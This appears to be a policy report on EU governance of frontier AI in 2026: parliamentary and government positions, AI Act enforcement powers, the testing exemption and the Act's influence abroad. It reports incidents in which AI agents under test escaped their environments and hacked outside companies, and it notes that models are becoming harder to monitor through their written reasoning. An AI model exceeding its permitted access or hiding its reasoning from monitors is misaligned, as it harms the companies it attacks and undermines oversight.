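The Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October. According to Soares, members broadly supported international cooperation, including with the United States and China, and several compared the possible dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons. Earlier that month, the Constitutional Affairs committee had backed a proposal for an AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation. In the debate, members disagreed about Europe's own law.

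The sharpest contrast was inside the EPP. Axel Voss, who belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, had already accused the Commission of working in ways unsuited to such fast change, and had found her September speech not ambitious enough on digital policy. In the debate he proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He wanted mandatory testing before AI systems go on the market, notification of incidents, and liability.

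For systemic-risk models, Article 55 and the Code already require testing and incident reports. Inspectors with international authority would be a larger step, because the Act still leaves most testing to the developer. The comparison with nuclear inspections is imperfect, because a model is a file that somebody can copy, which makes it harder to track than uranium.

Arba Kokalari, one of the two rapporteurs on the AI Omnibus, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet", saying they were asking for more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. She argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. Her position is hard to reconcile with von der Leyen's view that Europe can prosper without building frontier models.

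But Kokalari did not attack the model rules. She argued against new law on the grounds that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The rulebook is less complete than she claimed, because the law she steered through the Parliament delayed the high-risk rules. Since she relies on the Act to resist further regulation, she has some interest in keeping it, and she could find it awkward to argue later that its duties for frontier developers are unnecessary. She could still ask the Commission to apply them lightly.

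Two prominent members do not settle where the EPP's other members stand, and the debate did not put their views to a vote.

Michael McNamara of Renew, the other AI Omnibus rapporteur, concentrated on diplomacy. He said Europe had to talk to people it disagreed with, including China, and to those in the United States who were "sometimes allies". His reported remarks did not address how to apply the Act within Europe.

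The Socialists linked frontier safety to the rest of digital law. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the group, rejected self-regulation and wanted the EU to convene a global forum with the US, China and other technological powers. He also criticised the Commission for dropping the liability directive and for proposing, in another part of the simplification package, to ease the use of personal data in AI training.

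The Greens went furthest. Alexandra Geese said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", a reference to Amodei's essay and, less directly, to von der Leyen's use of it. Sergey Lagodinsky proposed an "AI restraint treaty" like past arms control agreements. It would build on the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for advanced AI, but would have binding rules and include both the US and China. When Kokalari complained about the demand for more regulation, Lagodinsky pointed to the summer's incidents, citing agents that had escaped their test environments and AI's growing hacking abilities.

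Soares quotes nobody from the ECR, the Patriots or the Europe of Sovereign Nations group. The June vote on the AI Omnibus is weak evidence of what these groups think about testing frontier models, because it concerned delays and simplification and took place before the breach.

| Politician | International rules | The EU's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen (Commission) | Cooperation with like-minded partners | Help the industry's own efforts to pace development |
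| Virkkunen (Commission) | Keep seeking an agreement despite US opposition | Keep enforcing the AI Act |
| Voss (EPP) | Inspections on the nuclear model | Enforce the Act better and add liability |
| Kokalari (EPP) | Lead in AI development in order to shape them | The AI Act is enough |
| McNamara (Renew) | Talk to China and the US | No position reported from the debate |
| Agius Saliba (S&D) | A global forum with the US and China | Bring back liability rules |
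| Lagodinsky (Greens) | A binding treaty | Stronger safeguards |
| Van Sparrentak (Greens) | No position reported from the debate | A liability act that covers testing |

### Liability returns

Much of the debate was about the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had already withdrawn. Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies with the makers of a phone charger that explodes at home. She said nobody would call such a charger innovative, and the manufacturer would have to pay. She told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please Trump.

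Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, again blamed national governments for the directive's failure and said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, had addressed part of this argument in an interview a few days earlier. He argued that a fine under the Act punishes a company but does not compensate anyone. The old problem of proof also remains, and is worse when a system has acted autonomously.

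The Hugging Face breach strengthens Benifei's argument in one respect. The revised Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, so a company hacked by an AI agent must rely on national law or a contract. But the withdrawn AI Liability Directive might not have helped such a company much either. Its rule on disclosing evidence covered only high-risk AI systems, which would rarely include a model still being tested by its developer.

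Van Sparrentak therefore asked for a liability act broader than the directive the Commission had withdrawn. It would cover the testing and development of AI as well as its use. Jahangir (2026) explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the incidents had intensified the dispute over who is responsible for harm during testing and before a commercial launch. Such a law would matter most for frontier developers, because victims could sue without waiting for the AI Office to act. It would also be harder to draft, since courts would have to decide how much care a developer owes to people who never bought or used its product.

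Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an unexpected supporter of the idea. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc, who cites Politico. The framework would apply to far fewer companies than the 2022 directive would have, which would remove one of the main political objections to liability, the cost to ordinary European businesses. It would not change liability for most harm to ordinary people.

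In October, supporters of liability rules still needed a new proposal from the Commission, and Síkela did not offer one. They also needed support from EPP members besides Voss, or enough votes from groups that had shown little interest. They would then need the agreement of the governments whose reluctance the Commission had just cited.

### Three statements by governments

Governments issued the first of three statements in the week after von der Leyen's speech. Norway and Finland led it (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate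 standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models cross agreed capability levels.

Sources count the signatories differently. The list of 21 September has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter mentions Finland, Norway and 20 others. The counts may differ because the statement was open to further leaders, or because someone counted the Commission as a country.

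Eight EU member states are on the first list: Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Latvia and Estonia. France, Italy and Poland are not on it. Neither are the US, China, Japan, India and the UK, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when the UK chairs the G20.

Germany's signature is the most striking, because in November 2023 the country had joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models. In 2026 its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed a call for "mandatory pre-deployment testing". The wording is looser than that phrase suggests, because the leaders call on companies to develop safety protocols that include such testing and do not say which authority would make it mandatory.

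On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. It also calls for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", a phrase that suits advocates of both simplification and safety. The text cites the September call as part of the groundwork, so France's absence from that list probably did not reflect opposition to its content.

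Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had signed in September too. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. The breached company and the developer of the models that broke into it therefore both signed the declaration four months later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

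The companies that signed the Paris Call promised outside testing and mechanisms for shutting models down. They did not agree on shared limits for risk. CeSIA, the French safety group, objected that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The objection is fair, though the EU already has legal powers over the same companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had already signed the EU's Code of Practice, and some of their promises in the Paris Call resemble their commitments under the Code. Google had signed the Code but stayed out of the Paris Call, and Meta had refused both.

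The leaders of the EU's member states discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November. The agenda covered both boosting Europe's AI industry and tackling the risks, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

The third statement, on 1 December, was less formal. Amodei had proposed several laws for frontier developers, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days after the training of a new frontier model. EU ministers responded by calling for a global agreement. Charter 97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), which relays a Politico report, gives their individual remarks:

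- Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, wanted the EU to take a single position and initiate the agreement. In October his government had proposed letting independent experts assess the work of frontier laboratories.
- Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, wanted Europe to take a more active part in drafting international rules.
- Liisa-Ly Pakosta of Estonia said that AI propaganda and autonomous weapons require a global approach.
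- Dariusz Standerski of Poland said that legislation was not enough, and that Europe also needed investment and automatic systems for responding to cyber threats.

Virkkunen, for her part, stressed cybersecurity and coordination between governments and companies.

| Member state | September call (list of 21 September) | Paris Call, November | Remarks in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Signed | Not signed | None reported |
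| France | Not signed | Signed | For international rules |
| Italy | Not signed | Not signed | None reported |
| Spain | Signed | Not signed | None reported |
| Poland | Not signed | Not signed | Investment and cyber defence as well as law |
| Netherlands | Signed | Signed | None reported |
| Finland | Signed | Signed | None reported |
| Estonia | Signed | Not signed | For a global approach |
| Hungary | Not signed | Not signed | For a single EU position and a global agreement |

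Italy is the only one of the five largest member states missing from all three. This may not be significant, since the Paris Call included only six countries and the December remarks came from whichever ministers spoke to reporters.

### Global rules and the EU's own

The eight member states on the September list have about 38% of the EU's population, just enough to block a law in the Council. In principle, these governments could stop an attempt to weaken the model rules, but none of them promised to. The September call does not mention the AI Act, although Article 55 and the Code already require much of what it asks of companies.

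Supporting a global agreement is also politically easier than strict enforcement at home. No government has to confront Washington over a particular company, and nobody can test the commitment until the US and China agree to negotiate. A government could sincerely want both, as Virkkunen says she does. It could also use the lack of global rules as a reason to enforce European ones less strictly, a hesitation that Satariano and Kang found in the Commission.

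Some actions show support for strict enforcement better than signing an international call does. Voss complained publicly about a Commission led by a member of his own party, and Hungary made a specific proposal for access to laboratories. A government could also back more staff for the AI Office. In the December remarks that Charter 97 reports, no minister asked for more staff or urged the Commission to use its powers to fine a developer or restrict a model.

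## Enforcement against US developers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies and had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It had not announced any model evaluations, formal proceedings or fines. The main legal difficulty is an exemption for testing, which may cover a model that escapes before its developer has released it.

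### From questions to fines

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In these dialogues, the AI Office and a developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces risks. They began in the year before enforcement, and the Commission expected them to continue after August 2026 and perhaps intensify. It keeps its formal powers for cases in which the dialogues are not enough.

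| Power | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand the developer's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance | It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access that can include source code | Documents have not settled whether the developer complies, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
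| Measures (Article 93) | Require the developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce risks needs an evaluation first |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

The Commission does not have to use these powers in order. It can fine a company for a misleading answer to its first request, or for breaching Article 55 even if the Commission has never tested the model.

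Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties and the duty to appoint a representative, but not with Article 55. If a developer breaches Article 55 by protecting its model poorly against theft, the Commission cannot order better security until it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can fine the developer or restrict sales without that finding. Withdrawal and recall are much harsher than an order to improve security, yet they need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

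A developer can also end the matter by offering commitments to reduce a risk. The Commission may make these commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This would let a company avoid a public finding of fault and let the AI Office, which is small, avoid a long case.

#### Testing a model

*Article 92* of the AI Act requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the Commission's testers demand the model's parameters, its source code, access to the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it works. Their access can match that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of the testers' activity, presumably so that the developer cannot learn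 the tests and train its next model to pass them.

Before August, when Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model, the Commission's spokesman said the Commission would use the new powers to get access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider, among other things, whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but awkward, since many of the people who can evaluate frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

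The 60-member scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. If the panel needs information from a developer for its own work, it can also ask the Commission to demand it under Article 91 of the Act.

#### How large a fine could be

The two limits in the European Commission's *Article 101* are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the percentage applies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. If the Commission fined Google in 2026 and counted the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases, the maximum would be

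0.03 × $403 billion ≈ $12.1 billion

For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum would be €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover. Actual fines would almost certainly be lower in both cases, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the company has made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

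#### How a case would run

The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers they regulate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission formally opens any case that may end in a fine, but it can request information and test models beforehand. It can also impose interim measures before opening a case, such as keeping a model off the market. These measures require only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, so they could stop a dangerous release faster than Article 93.

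Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission can extend this deadline, which is short for a dispute about the safety of a frontier model, though a developer will usually have known about the investigation for months. The developer can also ask for the documents in the file, but only a few of its outside lawyers and technical experts may see the unredacted versions.

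The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information about the conduct restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. The Commission therefore risks little legally by moving slowly, but the developer may have replaced the model several times before the Commission reaches a decision.

#### Complaints and whistleblowers

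The AI Office opened three reporting channels in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The first, a complaint tool, is open to anyone but covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The second lets companies that build on a GPAI model report its developer. They can allege breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. The third is for whistleblowers who work with AI companies.

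None of these channels works well for a company that a model has hacked. Unless the company builds on that developer's models, it can write to the AI Office but has no formal standing to complain about the model. Companies in the second channel can comment before the Commission closes a case that began with their complaint, but the hacked company would not have that right. The whistleblower tool may be more useful for loss-of-control risks, because most of the evidence is inside the developer.

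### What the Commission has asked

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes them from the recipients' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office evidently expected companies to have used the previous year to check whether their models qualified as GPAI or systemic-risk models, write their documentation and appoint a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

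Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the EU sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, so this first round did not single out American companies. Many recipients probably have no systemic-risk model, since the Code's chairs had written the safety chapter for far fewer companies.

The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not answer it falsely. The AI Act makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company for failing to comply with a request as well as for misleading it.

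OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking to the Commission by then. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters, 31 July) quotes a Commission official who said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The official left open whether the Commission would follow up formally.

The Commission's tone had sharpened by September. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, but he did not announce a recall. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

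In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that these requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The two companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests may have been part of the August round or a separate set.

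In November the Commission asked both companies further questions, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission probably asked for the number because it doubted that it had a complete list, although Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without being asked. The companies may have judged that incidents during testing fall outside that duty.

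The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers often watch for dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This works less well if the model writes out less of its reasoning, or if what it writes does not reflect how it reaches a decision. The question also matters for future models, not just the summer's incidents, because a safeguard that a developer described accurately in its last Model Report might not work on its next model.

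Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models, but the reported follow-up questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is slightly surprising because the Commission had warned companies outside the Code, such as Meta, to expect more requests.

#### No announced evaluation, proceedings or fine

The Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, although journalists have written that it is "investigating" them. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November and Mätzler's article of 2 December describe only requests for information. The safety groups that wrote to the European Council in November were still asking for evaluations and fines.

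The AI Office could be preparing an evaluation without having announced it. It would have to consult the AI Board first. Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting mentions no consultation, but that is only weak evidence that none took place. Four months is also a short time for such a case. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took about two years from opening proceedings against the social network X to fining it in December 2025.

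### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The dispute centres on Article 2(8), which says the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But Article 55, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models.

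The conflict became urgent when models being tested by their developers attacked other companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. This uncertainty predates the incidents; an April 2025 LexisNexis article discussed the Act's relevance during development.

#### The narrow reading

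On the narrow reading, Article 2 sets the Act's scope and Article 55 applies only within that scope, so if the Act does not cover testing, none of its duties apply to testing.

Other provisions support this. The preamble, in the copy on the Future of Life Institute's website, extends the exclusion to "product-oriented" research and testing, so a company cannot lose it merely by intending to sell the model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. An unreleased model would then not be a GPAI model, and so could not be a systemic-risk one.

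The word "development" in Article 55 still has some meaning on this reading. Once a model is on sale, its developer would have to consider risks that arose while the model was being built, such as tampered training data, and risks from developing later versions. But the developer would have no duty under the Act to prevent the model from escaping before its first release.

#### The broad reading

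Supporters of the broad reading can reply that several systemic-risk duties make sense only if they start before a model is placed on the market. The duty to notify the Commission can apply before training begins, and the Commission treats the duty to assess and reduce risks as beginning when the large training run starts. The Act's preamble also calls for developers to evaluate systemic-risk models, particularly before first placing them on the market.

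The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the model reached another company's computers. This is not its best argument, because the Act's rules on real-world testing concern trials that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its models inside one.

A stronger argument depends on which models escaped. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, its tests were not "prior to" release and the exemption would not apply. OpenAI might answer that it was testing a newer version, but the Commission's guidelines treat later versions from the same training run as the same model. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to comment on which versions were available in the EU, so the argument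 may depend on a fact the Commission has not made public.

#### Internal use

A developer might also use a powerful model inside the company for months without selling it. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses, but the European Commission says in its 2024 Q&A that this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission adds that a model can count as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

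If OpenAI used an unreleased model to write and maintain ChatGPT's code, the Commission could argue that this use was essential to a service OpenAI sells in Europe. That argument would be much harder to make about a safety test in a closed environment. A developer that used an unreleased model only in California could also dispute whether it had put anything into service in the EU.

The broad reading is more persuasive for a model that the developer later sells in the EU, because a duty to evaluate before release would otherwise mean little, but the narrow reading is stronger for a model that never reaches the EU market. That result is uncomfortable because developers may keep their most capable models for themselves.

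#### What the Code adds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. Several of its commitments apply before a model is released, including those on risk checks during training and on models that might copy themselves.

However, the Code cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2 excludes. If the Court of Justice adopted the narrow reading, a signatory that broke a commitment during testing might not have broken the law. The Code would still help the Commission as evidence that the companies agreed to a method in which risk management begins before release. It also requires a signatory that later puts the model on the market to explain in a Model Report why the risks are acceptable, which would be hard to do honestly without discussing an escape.

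The dispute only partly affects the November questions, because how a company has changed its security and risk assessment is relevant to models it already sells, whether or not the Act covered the original test. The Digital Services Act would not fill the gap in the AI Act's coverage. According to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface considers the Digital Services Act the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, but finds that it does not regulate how developers build or train models.

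OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before 2 August, when its power to impose fines under Article 101 began to apply. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failing continued after 2 August, such as inadequate security or failure to report an incident as required.

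### The AI Office's staff and its critics

In late September the New York Times reported that the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is probably the same team as the evaluation unit, which Stan reported had 36 people in late July. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request in August.

McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These posts are probably for supervising AI systems under the AI Omnibus rather than for doubling the safety team, since the Commission's 2025 estimate implied exactly 38 new staff for that supervision.

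Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, considers the planned staff and budget inadequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the group's recommendation that at least 160 people, about four times the current safety unit's staff, supervise GPAI models by 2030.

The AI Office has a legal right to demand access to models, but it has well under half as many people to use that right as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. By its own figures, the institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of £66 million a year. The UK set it up without a legal right to demand access, so it relies on agreements with developers.

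The Commission can partly make up for this with outside experts. It can appoint members of the scientific panel without a call for applications, and it has made Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. But advisers with other jobs are a poor substitute for a permanent team, particularly if a model has to be tested quickly before or after release.

Critics also accuse the AI Office of being too passive. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post", but the Commission official quoted by Reuters said the companies had informed the Commission first. Even if the official is right, the Commission learned of the breach because OpenAI chose to report it, so the official's account does not weaken Benifei's wider demand that the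 AI Office use its powers more actively.

The Commission's general reply is that enforcement has started. Regnier said in September that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper", and Virkkunen said in October that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps". Its preference for dialogue is reasonable when most leading developers have signed the Code and are answering questions, but less so for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the Commission's own AI Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

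The AI Office's shortage of staff may explain the lack of announced evaluations at least as well as any reluctance to confront American companies. The office can send similar questions to 30 developers at once, but thoroughly testing one frontier model could occupy much of its safety unit for weeks.

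## How much influence the EU has over frontier developers

The EU has probably had more effect on which risks frontier developers document than on which models they release or when. Its weakness was clearest in summer 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to an Anthropic model that the EU's cybersecurity agency had been promised.

### How EU rules reach companies abroad

The usual argument for European influence rests on the "Brussels effect", a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules. If running two versions of a product costs more than running one version that follows EU rules, the company uses that version everywhere. Other governments may then copy the law, sometimes with the support of companies that already comply.

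Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the Brussels effect argument to the AI Act three months before ChatGPT appeared. They thought large US companies with high-risk AI systems were especially likely to follow EU rules worldwide. The EU has since delayed its high-risk rules, so for now the argument depends more on the Act's rules for AI models.

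The EU has about 450 million people, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell there. Evaluations and reports cost these companies little compared with losing that market. But delaying a product in Europe costs much less than leaving. A developer short of computing power can use its chips to serve customers elsewhere, and may lose little revenue if Europeans wait a few months.

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its main concern was data protection law, so the case is better evidence about the effect of EU digital law in general than about the effect of the AI Act's model rules. In *The EU AI Act*, from September 2026, the law firm Slaughter and May expects the Act's uncertain reach to delay some features, and possibly whole products, for European customers.

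#### The cost of two versions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides of the argument about cost. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same trained model everywhere and give the full documentation only to its European customers. The paper cites Christoph's view that this second tier of compliance is cheap because the expensive part is building the model.

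The opposing argument, taken from Iradukunda, is that the Code of Practice's safety measures apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for its signatories.

Both arguments are right about different duties:

| Duty | Could a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Protect the model's parameters from theft | Hardly, because a thief needs only one copy |
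| Evaluate the model before release | There is little point, because the results hold wherever the same model is sold |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by running a separate European version |
| Monitor use and restrict access | Yes, by the customer's location |
| Send Model Reports and incident reports | Yes, because they go only to the AI Office |

The best public example of a worldwide change comes from the Act's transparency rules rather than its rules for systemic-risk models. In August 2026, as the transparency rules took effect, Anthropic began marking all of Claude's output worldwide, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. Slaughter and May note that Anthropic explicitly linked the change to the AI Act, but suspect that it also wanted to avoid the extra computing needed to run different models in different regions.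 Applying an EU rule everywhere to avoid maintaining regional versions is how the Brussels effect is supposed to work. The change also annoyed users outside Europe, because the marking slightly alters Claude's wording.

### Changes in the companies' safety frameworks

The best evidence of how the systemic-risk duties influence developers is in the documents they publish about how they manage risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) compared these documents with the Code. At that time, OpenAI's risk categories did not include manipulation, one of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess.

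OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers all four and is the company's public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. It in effect merges the EU's rules with California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Its definition of cyber offence follows the Code almost word for word, while other passages, such as the threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, come from SB 53.

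OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is limited. The company calls its approach "exploratory", sets no risk tiers, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be reasonable for influence operations, but the Code calls for measurable tiers for this risk too. The EU seems to have led OpenAI to include manipulation among the risks it covers, but not yet to change much about how it tests for manipulation.

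Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, and describes it as meeting SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The framework covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation, neither of which has a threshold in the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so that part probably comes from the EU's Code of Practice. The timing probably has more to do with SB 53, because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks and the Code generally does not.

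Google kept a single framework, while Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance documents. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, finds that this version explains more clearly how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations, including when it reassesses new versions of a model. According to the review, Anthropic and OpenAI did not need separate documents. Having two documents carries a risk, since a company can satisfy regulators with one and follow the other internally. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

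Companies were also already doing much of what the Code requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the Code's measures with existing company practices, and Anthropic said it signed because the Code advances principles it had long championed. The EU therefore had most influence where a company lacked a required practice or might later have dropped a voluntary one.

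The most important effects may be invisible from outside, because developers send Model Reports to the AI Office and not to the public. In an article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*, Lisa Soder of the think tank interface and Ema Prović of the AI Office expected the Office to gain its first view of how the most advanced developers manage risk. Neither the Office nor any developer has said publicly that this has led a company to delay a model or add a safeguard.

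### Copying by other lawmakers

Few countries have copied the AI Act's rules for models. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found 136 provisions on evaluating AI. Only six were in binding law, and only two of those, Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, applied to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, perhaps because the Korean law covers AI businesses in general.

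Other countries have adopted the Act's high-risk category, but none in the sample has adopted its category of GPAI models by name. The EU has postponed its own rules for high-risk systems.

CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that, except for Peru, other countries have shown little interest in the Act, and that only Canada and Brazil were preparing similar frameworks. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) concludes that the Act's impact abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different rules and learn from one another.

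The closest parallels to the model rules are in the United States. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared.

| | EU model rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Large developers must publish it |
| Evaluation | Required, using state-of-the-art methods | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk and publish a summary |
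| Use inside the company | Mostly outside the rules | Large developers must report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state |
| Power to test or withdraw a model | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also requires developers to publish safety protocols and gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents.

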